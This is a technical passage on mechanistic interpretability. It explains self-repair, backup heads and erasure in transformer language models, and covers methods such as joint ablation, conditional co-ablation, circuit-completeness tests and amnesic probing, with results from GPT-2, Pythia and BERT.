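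Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal never appears and a later head does the job instead.

Some of their evidence supports this. The backup heads copy names on some ordinary texts without ablation. They also do so on IOI sentences if they receive the residual stream that the name movers would have read. Some heads contribute less when a researcher adds their own output to their input, as the hypothesis predicts. But heads that perform very common operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes. Rushing and Nanda present the idea as speculative, and it probably applies only to some tasks.

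### Which responses count as redundancy

A component is redundant only if another can do the same work, so most of these responses don't qualify.

| Response | In the intact model | After the ablation | Evidence of redundancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | σ divides the whole stream | σ shrinks, amplifying what remains | No, a side effect of changing the stream's length |
| Neurons that erase less | They cancel part of the component's output | They have less to cancel | No |
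| Heads that suppress less | They lower the predicted word's logit | They have less to suppress | No |
| Heads that take over | They contribute little | They supply the answer themselves | Yes |

Rescaling can enlarge a preference that other components produce, but it can't create one. When erasure or suppression weakens, the later component stops removing the part of the head's contribution that never reached the output. In the example with x and −0.7x, the head adds only 0.3x overall, and ablation measures this correctly. Direct logit attribution is misleading here because it assigns the head the full x. When another head takes over, the ablation score could mislead because it leaves out work that the ablated head was doing.

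Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these responses on the IOI task with an exact account of the loss:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the direct contribution that the targeted heads lose, and harm is the drop in the logit difference. Release is the reduction in suppression, and backup is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers. The experiment removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model compensated for 0.97. Release accounted for 0.32 of this, backup for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

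"Backup" is broader in this account than in the table above. It includes neurons that erase less, so even the 0.51 is not all redundancy. Release cannot exceed the amount that the suppressing heads had been subtracting. In GPT-2 XL that amount was 0.41, so removing the ten heads had already released most of it.

The balance depends heavily on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, and the table shows the smallest and largest.

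| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model, as a share of the logit difference | about 25% | about 5% |
| Share of a 0.5 deficit left after release | about 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder offset by other heads, at a deficit of about 0.8 | about 80% | about 9% |
| Change in the logit difference at a deficit of 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.38 |

Removing the same amount of direct contribution slightly improved the answer in the small model but caused most of the expected damage in the large one. The same trend appeared in OPT, another family of models. These results cover only one task, but they give good reason not to assume that larger models repair themselves as much as GPT-2 small does.

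Whether a component seems to be erasing less or taking over can also depend on how strong the intervention is. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four instruction-tuned models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and they weakened or reversed those neurons' signal in steps. Of 81 later units, 68 responded nearly in proportion, and 52 of those moved against the signal. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the verdict score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. It would have seemed to be just erasing less under a mild intervention, but acting as a backup under a strong one.

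### Freezing the later components

Recomputing direct effects shows which components changed, but a component that changed may not have protected the answer. Its direct effect also leaves out anything it does through components further on. To measure what the response was worth, the analyst can ablate again while preventing it:

1. Run the intact model and store the output of every component.
2. Ablate A, let everything later recompute, and record the drop.
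3. Ablate A again, but overwrite the suspected components with their stored outputs. Let everything else recompute.
4. Subtract the drop in step 2 from the drop in step 3.

In the invented example, the ordinary ablation of A lowers the logit difference by 0.6. If the drop is 1.4 with B frozen, B's response was offsetting 0.8 of it. If freezing B makes no difference, B's rise had no net effect on the logit difference, perhaps because another component cancelled it.

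Freezing every later component and σ must reproduce A's direct effect of 2.0, so it mainly serves as a check on the code. Leaving only σ free isolates the effect of rescaling. If the drop is then 1.8, rescaling accounts for the 0.2 difference. Rushing and Nanda used this comparison to show that normalisation alone repairs some of the loss.

Gupta and colleagues froze selected responding heads at the last position. Overwriting any head's output could do some damage, so for comparison they did the same to heads that had hardly responded. They report that the selected responses protected the answer at every model size, even in the large models where the net backup was small.

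The freezing test establishes whether a later component compensated, but not whether it is redundant with A. In the toy cases, freezing the backup and freezing the eraser each gave a drop of 2. A strongly negative direct effect in the intact model, like E's, suggests erasure or suppression. A direct effect near zero suggests that the component may be a backup, and removing it together with A would test this.

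### Is self-repair an artefact?

Rushing and Nanda apply the objection about unnatural replacement values to self-repair. What looks like repair may be an accidental result of pushing the model outside its normal range. They first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but rescaling turned out to be a by-product of normalisation, and they suspect that other cases could have similarly uninteresting explanations.

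It is also unclear why training would make a model able to compensate for missing components, since components don't go missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it. They call this conjecture and offer no evidence for it.

Both papers still found self-repair when they replaced outputs with ones the model had produced on other text. Using these natural values answers only part of the objection because, as Li and Janson argued, a natural value can conflict with the rest of the residual stream.

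A better reply is that some of the responding components behave the same way when nobody intervenes. Head 10.7 suppresses copied words on ordinary web text, and its weights show why it should do less when there is less to suppress. The responses that Ahmad and colleagues found also stayed proportional while the signal was within its natural range. The models' weights partly predicted how strong these responses were, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

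Gupta and colleagues found compensation without deleting anything. They rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, which left the heads active but less accurate. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. They deliberately made the rounding crude, so the damage is still artificial, but it is closer than deletion to something that happens to models in practice.

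Together, these results make it unlikely that suppression and erasure are artefacts. The case is weaker for dormant backups, which by definition do little on the inputs where they would be needed. The best evidence for them is that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on other texts. This shows that the heads can copy names, but not that training produced this ability as a backup for other heads. To reduce the risk of artefacts, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation, altering only particular routes between components, or avoiding zero ablation.

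Models can also recover when their inputs, rather than their internal values, are damaged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models could often still continue a sequence correctly when some of its numbers were missing or wrong. Garg and Beck also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words.

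This bears only indirectly on the objection. It shows that a model can recover from a kind of damage absent from its training, which makes recovery from an ablation less surprising. However, Garg and Beck call it a related but distinct problem, and they did not measure whether later components contributed more when earlier ones contributed less. The undamaged part of a sequence may contain enough information to continue it, in which case the redundancy is in the input. In their ten-layer model, the internal vectors on successful examples stayed close to those from the undamaged input, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. On failures, the similarity was about 0.40 by the last layer. This pattern would fit equally well whether the damage never spread far or a backup repaired it.

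## Removing components together to find redundancy

An analyst can test whether A is redundant by removing it together with its suspected partner and comparing the damage with the damage from removing each one alone. Freezing a later component can show that it compensated for A, but can't distinguish a backup from an eraser.

### Reading a joint effect

In each of these small cases, removing both components lowers the logit difference by 2.

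| Case | Removing A alone | Removing B alone | Removing both | Joint effect minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Serial chain | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The last column is the interaction between A and B, which equals how much removing A changes the effect of removing B. In the backup case, removing B doesn't affect performance while A is present, but lowers it by 2 once A is gone. In the chain, A feeds into B, and B feeds into the answer. Removing either one breaks the chain, so removing the other has no further effect.

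A joint effect above the sum therefore suggests that the components can substitute for each other, and a joint effect below the sum suggests a chain. But the joint effect also falls below the sum when the model needs both components at the same time, or when the score has reached its floor. If a model is right 60% of the time and removing either of two components lowers its accuracy by 40 points, removing both can't lower it by 80. This interaction is positive for interchangeable components, whereas the interaction between noising and denoising was negative because it compared a single component with the rest of the model.

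Some papers use "redundancy" for a joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects. This makes sense when components are restored to a corrupted run instead of removed from a clean one. If either A or B is enough, restoring A adds 2, restoring B adds 2, and restoring both still adds 2. The same definition applied to removals would describe the chain, where neither component can replace the other.

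An eraser can also make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. In the toy erasure case, the separate drops from removing A and E are 0 and −2, and the joint drop is 0, so the interaction is +2, the same as for the backup. Removing the partner alone distinguishes the two cases, because it changes nothing if the partner is a backup but raises the logit difference if it is an eraser. The joint drop also differs, at 2 for the backup and 0 for the eraser.

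Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by replacing each head's output with its output on sentences with unrelated names. Removing negative name mover 10.7 from the intact model raised the logit difference by 1.25, but removing it once the name movers were gone lowered the difference by 0.27. These effects differ by about 1.5, a larger interaction than any they report for a backup head. Ranking heads by interaction alone would therefore put a suppressing head at the top of the list of substitutes.

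The heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups gave mixed results. Removing 10.2 lowered performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Removing 11.2 raised performance by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 without the name movers. For 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, the effect changed by at most 0.02, so on this test they look like independent contributors. Wang and colleagues used averages as replacements and measured direct effects, which may explain part of the disagreement.

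The same experiment found clear chains, in which one head acts through another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each head that detects the repeated name with each head that steers the name movers away from it. In all 36 pairs, removing both heads had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, by 0.004 to 0.503.

Redundancy is easier to see when an analyst removes whole groups of components. Gong and colleagues set the name movers and the eight backups to zero on IOI sentences where the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

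| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the drops from removing single heads add up to roughly the drop from removing the whole group, or slightly less. Removing both groups together causes a drop of 1.30, while the two separate group drops add up to only 0.58. The redundancy is therefore between the groups. It is incomplete, since about half of the logit difference remains when all eleven heads are removed.

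Ablating very large sets of components can have effects that fit neither a substitute nor a chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The other heads help while the circuit is present, but push the model towards the wrong name once it is gone.

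### Too many sets to test

Testing every pair of components would miss some of the redundancy in a model. Suppose that any one of three components can supply the answer. Removing one or two of them does not change performance, but removing all three lowers it. Every single effect and every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and the three-way interaction accounts for the whole drop.

The number of possible sets grows quickly with set size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven, which is the total number of name movers and backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that exact search is infeasible for current models. Wang and colleagues first worked out what the name movers did, then found the backups by removing the name movers as a group.

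### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn that approach into a general method, conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a set S of components already known to matter, such as the name movers. The method then looks for other components whose removal does more damage once S is gone:

score of u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

To measure the size of an effect, the method computes the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits when u is ablated, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Suppose "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 0.5. If ablating u lowers only Mary's logit, by 1, the variance is 0.25. If ablating u after S lowers only Mary's logit, by 3, the variance is 2.25, so u scores 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.0. Lowering every logit equally gives a variance of 0, as it should, because the probabilities don't change.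 The analyst doesn't need to specify the right answer.

The score compares effect sizes, so it distinguishes backups from erasers. A backup's effect grows once S is removed, while an eraser's shrinks because it has nothing left to erase, which makes its score negative. Gong and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the change in their direct logit attribution, and that ranking repeatedly put head 10.7 in the top eight.

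The change in u's effect when S is removed provably equals the sum of every interaction between u and any subset of S. If three components are interchangeable, setting S to two of them exposes the third, which no test of pairs could do. Interactions of opposite sign can still cancel in the sum. Besides the ordinary run of the model, the method needs two runs per candidate and one shared run with S removed. Testing the 141 heads other than the name movers therefore takes 283 runs over the test sentences, compared with 567 for testing each head's interaction with each name mover separately.

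### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

The proof that intact-model scores can miss a backup uses a small model like this one:

L = 1 + 2 × (q + (1 − q) × b)

Here q is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 once the analyst ablates them. The backup's output b is 1, or 0 if the analyst ablates the backup. A second component, n, also has an output of 1, but nothing in the model depends on it.

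In the intact model q is 1, so L is 3 whatever the value of b. Ablating b has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is 0. The same is true of n. Because b and n also have identical outputs, any score computed only from outputs, gradients and ablation effects must rank them equally. Once q is 0, L becomes 1 + 2b, so ablating b lowers L by 2, while ablating n still has no effect.

The proof applies only to perfectly dormant backups and to scores that use a component's own output, gradient and ablation effect. We may still be able to identify a backup from other measurements of the intact model, such as where a head attends or whether its output is large on the same sentences as the name movers' outputs.

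### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues set S to the three name movers and tested how well different scores ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking | Removes the name movers? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | No | 0.603 |
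| GradDrop, the best intact-model attribution score | No | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Yes | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the size of the name movers' outputs | No | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Compares both states | 0.941 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 |
| Change in direct logit attribution | Compares both states | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Taking the same before-and-after difference with GradDrop gives 0.938, almost as good as conditional co-ablation.

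The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 exaggerates how hidden these backups are, because two other measurements of the intact model, attention to the correct name and correlation with the name movers, did about as well as conditional co-ablation. However, the attention measurement works only if the analyst already knows what a backup name mover should attend to, and both measurements benefit from all eight backups being in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers alone, conditional co-ablation scores 0.909, attention 0.788, and correlation 0.776.

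Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads and about six of the top 20 are documented backups. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed because they labelled heads using a 2% threshold on direct effects.

The labels might favour the method, since Wang and colleagues also found the backups by removing name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. They chose heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. This gave five heads, three of which were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered the list with an AUC of 0.983.

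### Does it matter which heads are removed?

Damaging any part of a model might make other heads more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much removing them hurt task performance, and in how much it shifted the model's output. Removing these control sets identified the backup heads with an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is strong evidence that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

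The analyst doesn't need to know the whole primary set, since supplying a single name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads does more harm. Supplying four of them alongside the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

Rescaling by the normalisation layers doesn't explain the result either. With their scales fixed at the intact values, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in four equal steps instead of removing them at once. The average effect of ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104, which is more consistent with the steady response Ahmad and colleagues found than with a sudden switch.

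### Freezing and removing the selected heads

A high ranking doesn't prove that the labelled heads protect the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, then froze different groups of heads at their outputs from the intact model and measured the further loss.

| Frozen heads | Further loss in logit difference | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The eight documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
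| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by correlation with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by GradDrop | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

Freezing the heads selected by conditional co-ablation clearly hurts the model's performance. But freezing the GradDrop selection, which contains no documented backups, hurts it even more. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing a suppressing head would also hurt performance, because the head would keep suppressing at full strength after the name movers were removed.

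For a more specific test, they compared removing the name movers and each selection with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. An error of 0.99 is large relative to the intact model's logit difference of 2.57, though Gong and colleagues describe the result as a close match. The full output distribution matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for conditional co-ablation and 0.47 for random heads.

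### Results on other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so tests elsewhere are less direct. Gong and colleagues used induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. For each method, in eight models from six families, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more that the method had selected. They divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing the same four heads with ten random ones.

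Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing randomly chosen heads in all eight models, from 1.88 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.46 times in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over the families, the ratio was 6.70, compared with 6.86 for GradDrop on the intact model and 6.59 for ordinary attribution patching. A method can score well on this test by finding heads that were already important before the removal, so the results provide little evidence that conditional co-ablation finds dormant backups outside GPT-2 small.

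A separate experiment measured repair directly in twelve settings by removing a primary set and then freezing one head at a time. The scores agreed with the measured repair in eleven settings, but the agreement was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. Conditional co-ablation seems best suited to listing candidates, which the analyst then has to test.

### Heads that look dispensable one at a time

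Redundancy can also make a group of active heads look useless. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had four layers of four heads and one MLP, for 20 components in total. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven.

Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when each was mean-ablated. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 over nine models trained on reversal, but only 0.27 over ten models trained on sorting. In one sorting model the correlation was −0.18. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

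Unlike attribution patching, this gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a component's weights, in any direction. A component can therefore have a large gradient and a small ablation effect even if nothing compensates for its removal.

Ye called components "Gradient Bloats" if they ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, removing one such head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

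Ye calls this a 14-fold excess, but gets that figure by dividing the joint drop by the average drop for one head. The proper comparison is with the sum of the separate drops, which depends on how many heads Ye removed together, a number the paper doesn't give. Ye lists 35 such heads across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed all of them, the separate drops would add up to about 11 points per model, making the excess about 4-fold. If it removed only two per model, they would add up to 6.2 points, making the excess about 7-fold. The 4-fold figure is more likely, because a separate test that removed only the top two heads lowered accuracy by 25.4 points.

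An excess of that size still suggests redundancy, though the results vary widely. The joint drop was only 10 points in one model, while in two others accuracy fell to zero and could not fall further. Ye also measured only whether the entire output list was correct. Accuracy doesn't reflect damage too small to change the answer, so it can make independent heads look redundant.

The heads are not epiphenomenal, because sorting depends on them as a group. The name "Bloats" is misleading in this respect.

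### Which substitutes belong in a circuit

Researchers judge a circuit by three standards. It is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model when researchers ablate everything outside it. It is complete if it includes all the parts that the model uses or could use for the task. It is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Redundant components bring completeness and minimality into conflict, because the model could use a substitute but doesn't need it while the component it would replace still works.

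Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse the conflict by treating the connections into a component as one of three kinds of gate. (They are a different group from the developers of UNPACK.) An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Their toy transformer has two heads that each output 1, and it implements the gates with the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

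```
AND:    output = ReLU(x - 1)
OR:     output = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)
ADDER:  output = ReLU(x)
```

Here x is the sum of the two heads' outputs. For the ADDER gate, one head's output is raised to 1.5 so that the two contributions differ. The OR gate outputs 1 when at least one head is present and 0 when both are removed.

Suppose an analyst wants the smallest faithful circuit. Including only one of the OR gate's heads already gives the correct output. Adding the other would make the circuit larger but no more faithful, so the analyst leaves it out.

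To test completeness, Chen and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and check that the task fails. If two heads feed an OR gate and the circuit contains only one of them, the other remains in the model and the gate still outputs 1. A complete circuit must therefore contain both. With an AND gate, the circuit needs to contain only one input to pass this test, because removing either input disables the gate.

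| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit keeps | Smallest complete circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Every input | Any one input |
| OR | Any one input | Every input |
| ADDER | Every input | Every input |

A circuit that is both faithful and complete must include every input to all three gates. Wang and colleagues instead test completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the whole model, then checking that the two still behave alike. A circuit without the backups also fails this test, because removing the name movers disables it while the whole model, which still has the backups, keeps working.

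Gong and colleagues ran a version of that test on the IOI circuit. They compared how much removing the name movers changed the logit difference in the circuit and in the whole model. The gap was 0.47 without the backups and 0.30 with the documented ones. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, while adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers' removal reduced it to 0.18. Only one of those last eight was a documented backup, so matching the model's total response doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads.

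### Recovering both substitutes

The choice of which substitute to keep may be arbitrary. ACDC, the search method of Conmy and colleagues, tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those that seem not to matter. In an OR gate, it removes whichever input it tests first, because the other input is enough to activate the gate. Removing the second input would then break the gate, so ACDC keeps it. An analyst might conclude that the first input is irrelevant and the second essential, even though ACDC would have kept the first if it had tested them in the opposite order.

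Chen and colleagues recover both inputs to a gate by running each search with noising and denoising. Noising misses inputs to OR gates, so a connection found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate. Denoising misses inputs to AND gates, so a connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate. A connection found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. The combined version of ACDC adds the effects of noising and denoising a connection and keeps the connection if the total exceeds a threshold.

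A test of the classification on IOI in GPT-2 small removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one supposed OR connection had little effect. Removing two supposed AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two supposed ADDER connections did considerably more damage than removing one. The OR gates that ACDC found also tended to connect heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head.

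On IOI and two other tasks, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits with the same number of connections found by noising alone. The combined searches also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and compared the resulting circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections found by learned masks, the noising-only circuits differed from one another by about 90 more connections on average than the combined ones did. Both kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, as the theory predicts, so checking only faithfulness would give a researcher little reason to look for the missing substitutes.

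Sorting connections into gates depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the noising search keeps many more connections, some inputs to ADDER gates will appear only in its circuit and look like inputs to AND gates. The method also misses proportional backups, because noising and denoising both had an effect of 0 in that toy case.

### Co-activation and Shapley values

Choosing which components to remove together takes less compute if they are grouped by co-activation, meaning that they tend to be active on the same inputs. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads this way, then compared the damage from ablating each group with the damage from ablating matched random groups. The groups passed this test in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. They failed in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some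 of its MLP blocks. The clustering signal there was 3.05 standard deviations above that of random groupings, yet removing the heads improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that a co-activation group is only a proposal until ablation confirms it. Even when a group passes, its effect may come from one important head, so the analyst still needs to measure each head's effect separately to tell whether the heads are redundant.

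Shapley values, a method from game theory, don't require an analyst to choose which set of components to remove. They average the damage from removing a component over all possible orders of removing the components one by one. In the backup case, removing A does 0 damage if A goes first and 2 if it goes after B, so A's value is 1, and so is B's. The dormant backup gets credit that no single ablation would give it. But the independent components also get 1 each, and so do the links in the serial chain, where the damage is 2 for the first link removed and 0 for the second. Shapley values can therefore show that a component matters in some combination, but they do not distinguish between substitutes, independent contributors and parts of a chain. The number of orders also grows even faster than the number of sets, so in practice an analyst can only sample them.

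## Testing whether a component is epiphenomenal

An ablation that produces no measurable change is only weak evidence that a component is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect. The result would look the same if the replacement value still carried the component's signal, if a backup took over, or if there were too few test sentences to detect a small effect. By contrast, one joint ablation can be enough to show that a component is redundant, because a drop in performance is evidence of an effect.

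The analyst has to rule out these explanations one by one. The order below begins with the quickest tests.

| Test | What a null result might otherwise hide |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the ablation with several replacement values | A replacement that preserves the signal |
| 2. Remove the component together with its likely substitutes | A backup |
| 3. Look for a later component that erases its output | Useful work done before the erasure |
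| 4. Cut each outgoing path separately | Paths whose effects cancel |
| 5. Try other behaviours and inputs | A use somewhere else |
| 6. Report an upper bound on the effect | An effect too small for the test to detect |

If a component scores near zero under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, the choice of replacement activation is unlikely to be the reason. To check whether other components compensate for its removal, an analyst can ablate it together with the candidate substitutes found by conditional co-ablation and any others known to do the same job. Nobody can test every set of substitutes, but analysts can report which sets they tried.

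Sometimes the weights are enough to tell, without an experiment. Suppose a matrix W reads the residual stream h, and a component adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v does not affect anything W computes. The null space of W is the set of all such vectors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) extends the idea to everything after a given layer. Its "behavioural null space" contains the changes that leave the final output the same on every input in a chosen set, though they can still alter activations in the layers in between.

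This kind of proof works for some directions inside an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. The proof rarely works for a whole head. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small that lies in the null space of every later component. Anything a head writes there can therefore affect at least one later component, so a claim that it has no effect must rest on measurement.

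### Erased writing in gelu-4l

The clearest published example of erasure is in gelu-4l, a transformer with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had conjectured that some components might clear out old information to make room for new, because a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) tested this conjecture in gelu-4l.

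To track how much of a component's output remains, Janiak and colleagues use a projection ratio:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

Here b is what the component wrote and a is the stream at some later point. If b is (2, 0) and a is (2, 5), the ratio is 4/4 = 1, so all of b is still in the stream. If another component then adds (−1.76, 0), the stream becomes (0.24, 5) and the ratio falls to 0.12.

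On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 0.2 rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Janiak and colleagues then applied the ratio to the output of each later component. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 (heads 2.2 to 2.7) consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2. Their combined output removed a median of 91% of what head 0.2 had written, with an interquartile range of 70% to 113%.

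The six heads might have written in that direction regardless of head 0.2's output. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the values the six heads copy and left the rest of their input unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure was a response to head 0.2.

Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading for both the head that writes an output and the heads that erase it. Janiak and colleagues computed direct logit attribution for the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 texts. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on head 0.2. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.70, and for every 1.0 that head 0.2 appeared to contribute, the six heads subtracted about 0.61 on average. An analyst who read the scores separately might conclude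 that head 0.2 promotes a word and the layer 2 heads independently suppress it, when much of the effect comes from the layer 2 heads removing what head 0.2 wrote.

They also built prompts to exploit the problem, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07. Direct logit attribution gives head 0.2 substantial credit for this preference. That credit hardly changed when they fed head 0.2 unrelated text instead, using 300 different examples, so the head was plainly not using the prompt to work out the answer. The scores of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal under the same test. Three more prompts gave the same result.

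Janiak and colleagues conclude that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to these predictions, but their evidence supports a slightly narrower claim. A head that always raises the "bottom" logit still contributes to it unless that effect is fully erased, and a slope of 0.61 leaves over a third of the effect. The paper also doesn't report what happens to the predictions when head 0.2 is removed. The head's output was intact throughout layer 1, where other components could have used it, and Janiak and colleagues' definition of erasure includes a step in which other components use the output before it is erased. Head 0.2 could therefore be essential to the model even if almost nothing it writes reaches the output directly.

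### Cutting one path at a time

The intervention on the layer 2 heads is an example of cutting a single path. The analyst subtracts A's output from the input to one later component, leaves it in place for all the others, and lets everything downstream recompute. An attention head has three inputs to test, because its queries, keys and values each read the residual stream separately.

Suppose A's total effect is zero. If cutting the direct path to the logits lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and cutting the path through E raises it by 2.0, A has two strong effects that cancel, as in the toy erasure case. If no path has an effect above 0.02, A is idle. A is epiphenomenal in the intact model in both cases, but in the first case it could start to affect the output on any input where E responds differently, or after further training that changes E.

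A head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 409 paths: three into each of the 132 later heads, one into each of the 12 MLP layers, and one to the logits. Testing them in groups is faster, but opposite effects within a group can cancel and go unnoticed.

### Information that is present but not used

Researchers often find out what a model represents by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the model uses the information by removing it and measuring how well the model still predicts words.

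They studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the information removed from BERT's final layer.

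| Property | Probe (most common label) | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

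A probe easily finds phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT seems to use it. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

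Phrase boundaries looked epiphenomenal only in the final layer and only when BERT could see the word it was predicting, which shows why the fifth test is necessary. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, intact accuracy was 57.7%. Removing the starts or ends of phrases lowered it to 56.9% or 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.5% or 57.3%. The drops from removing phrase boundaries are small, but they suggest that BERT uses this information. Removing it from the middle layers also did more damage than removing it elsewhere, so BERT may have finished using it before the final layer.

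Later layers can also recover information after it is removed, much as a backup head takes over for a missing one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, without masking the input word, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers can sometimes use what remains to rebuild what was removed.

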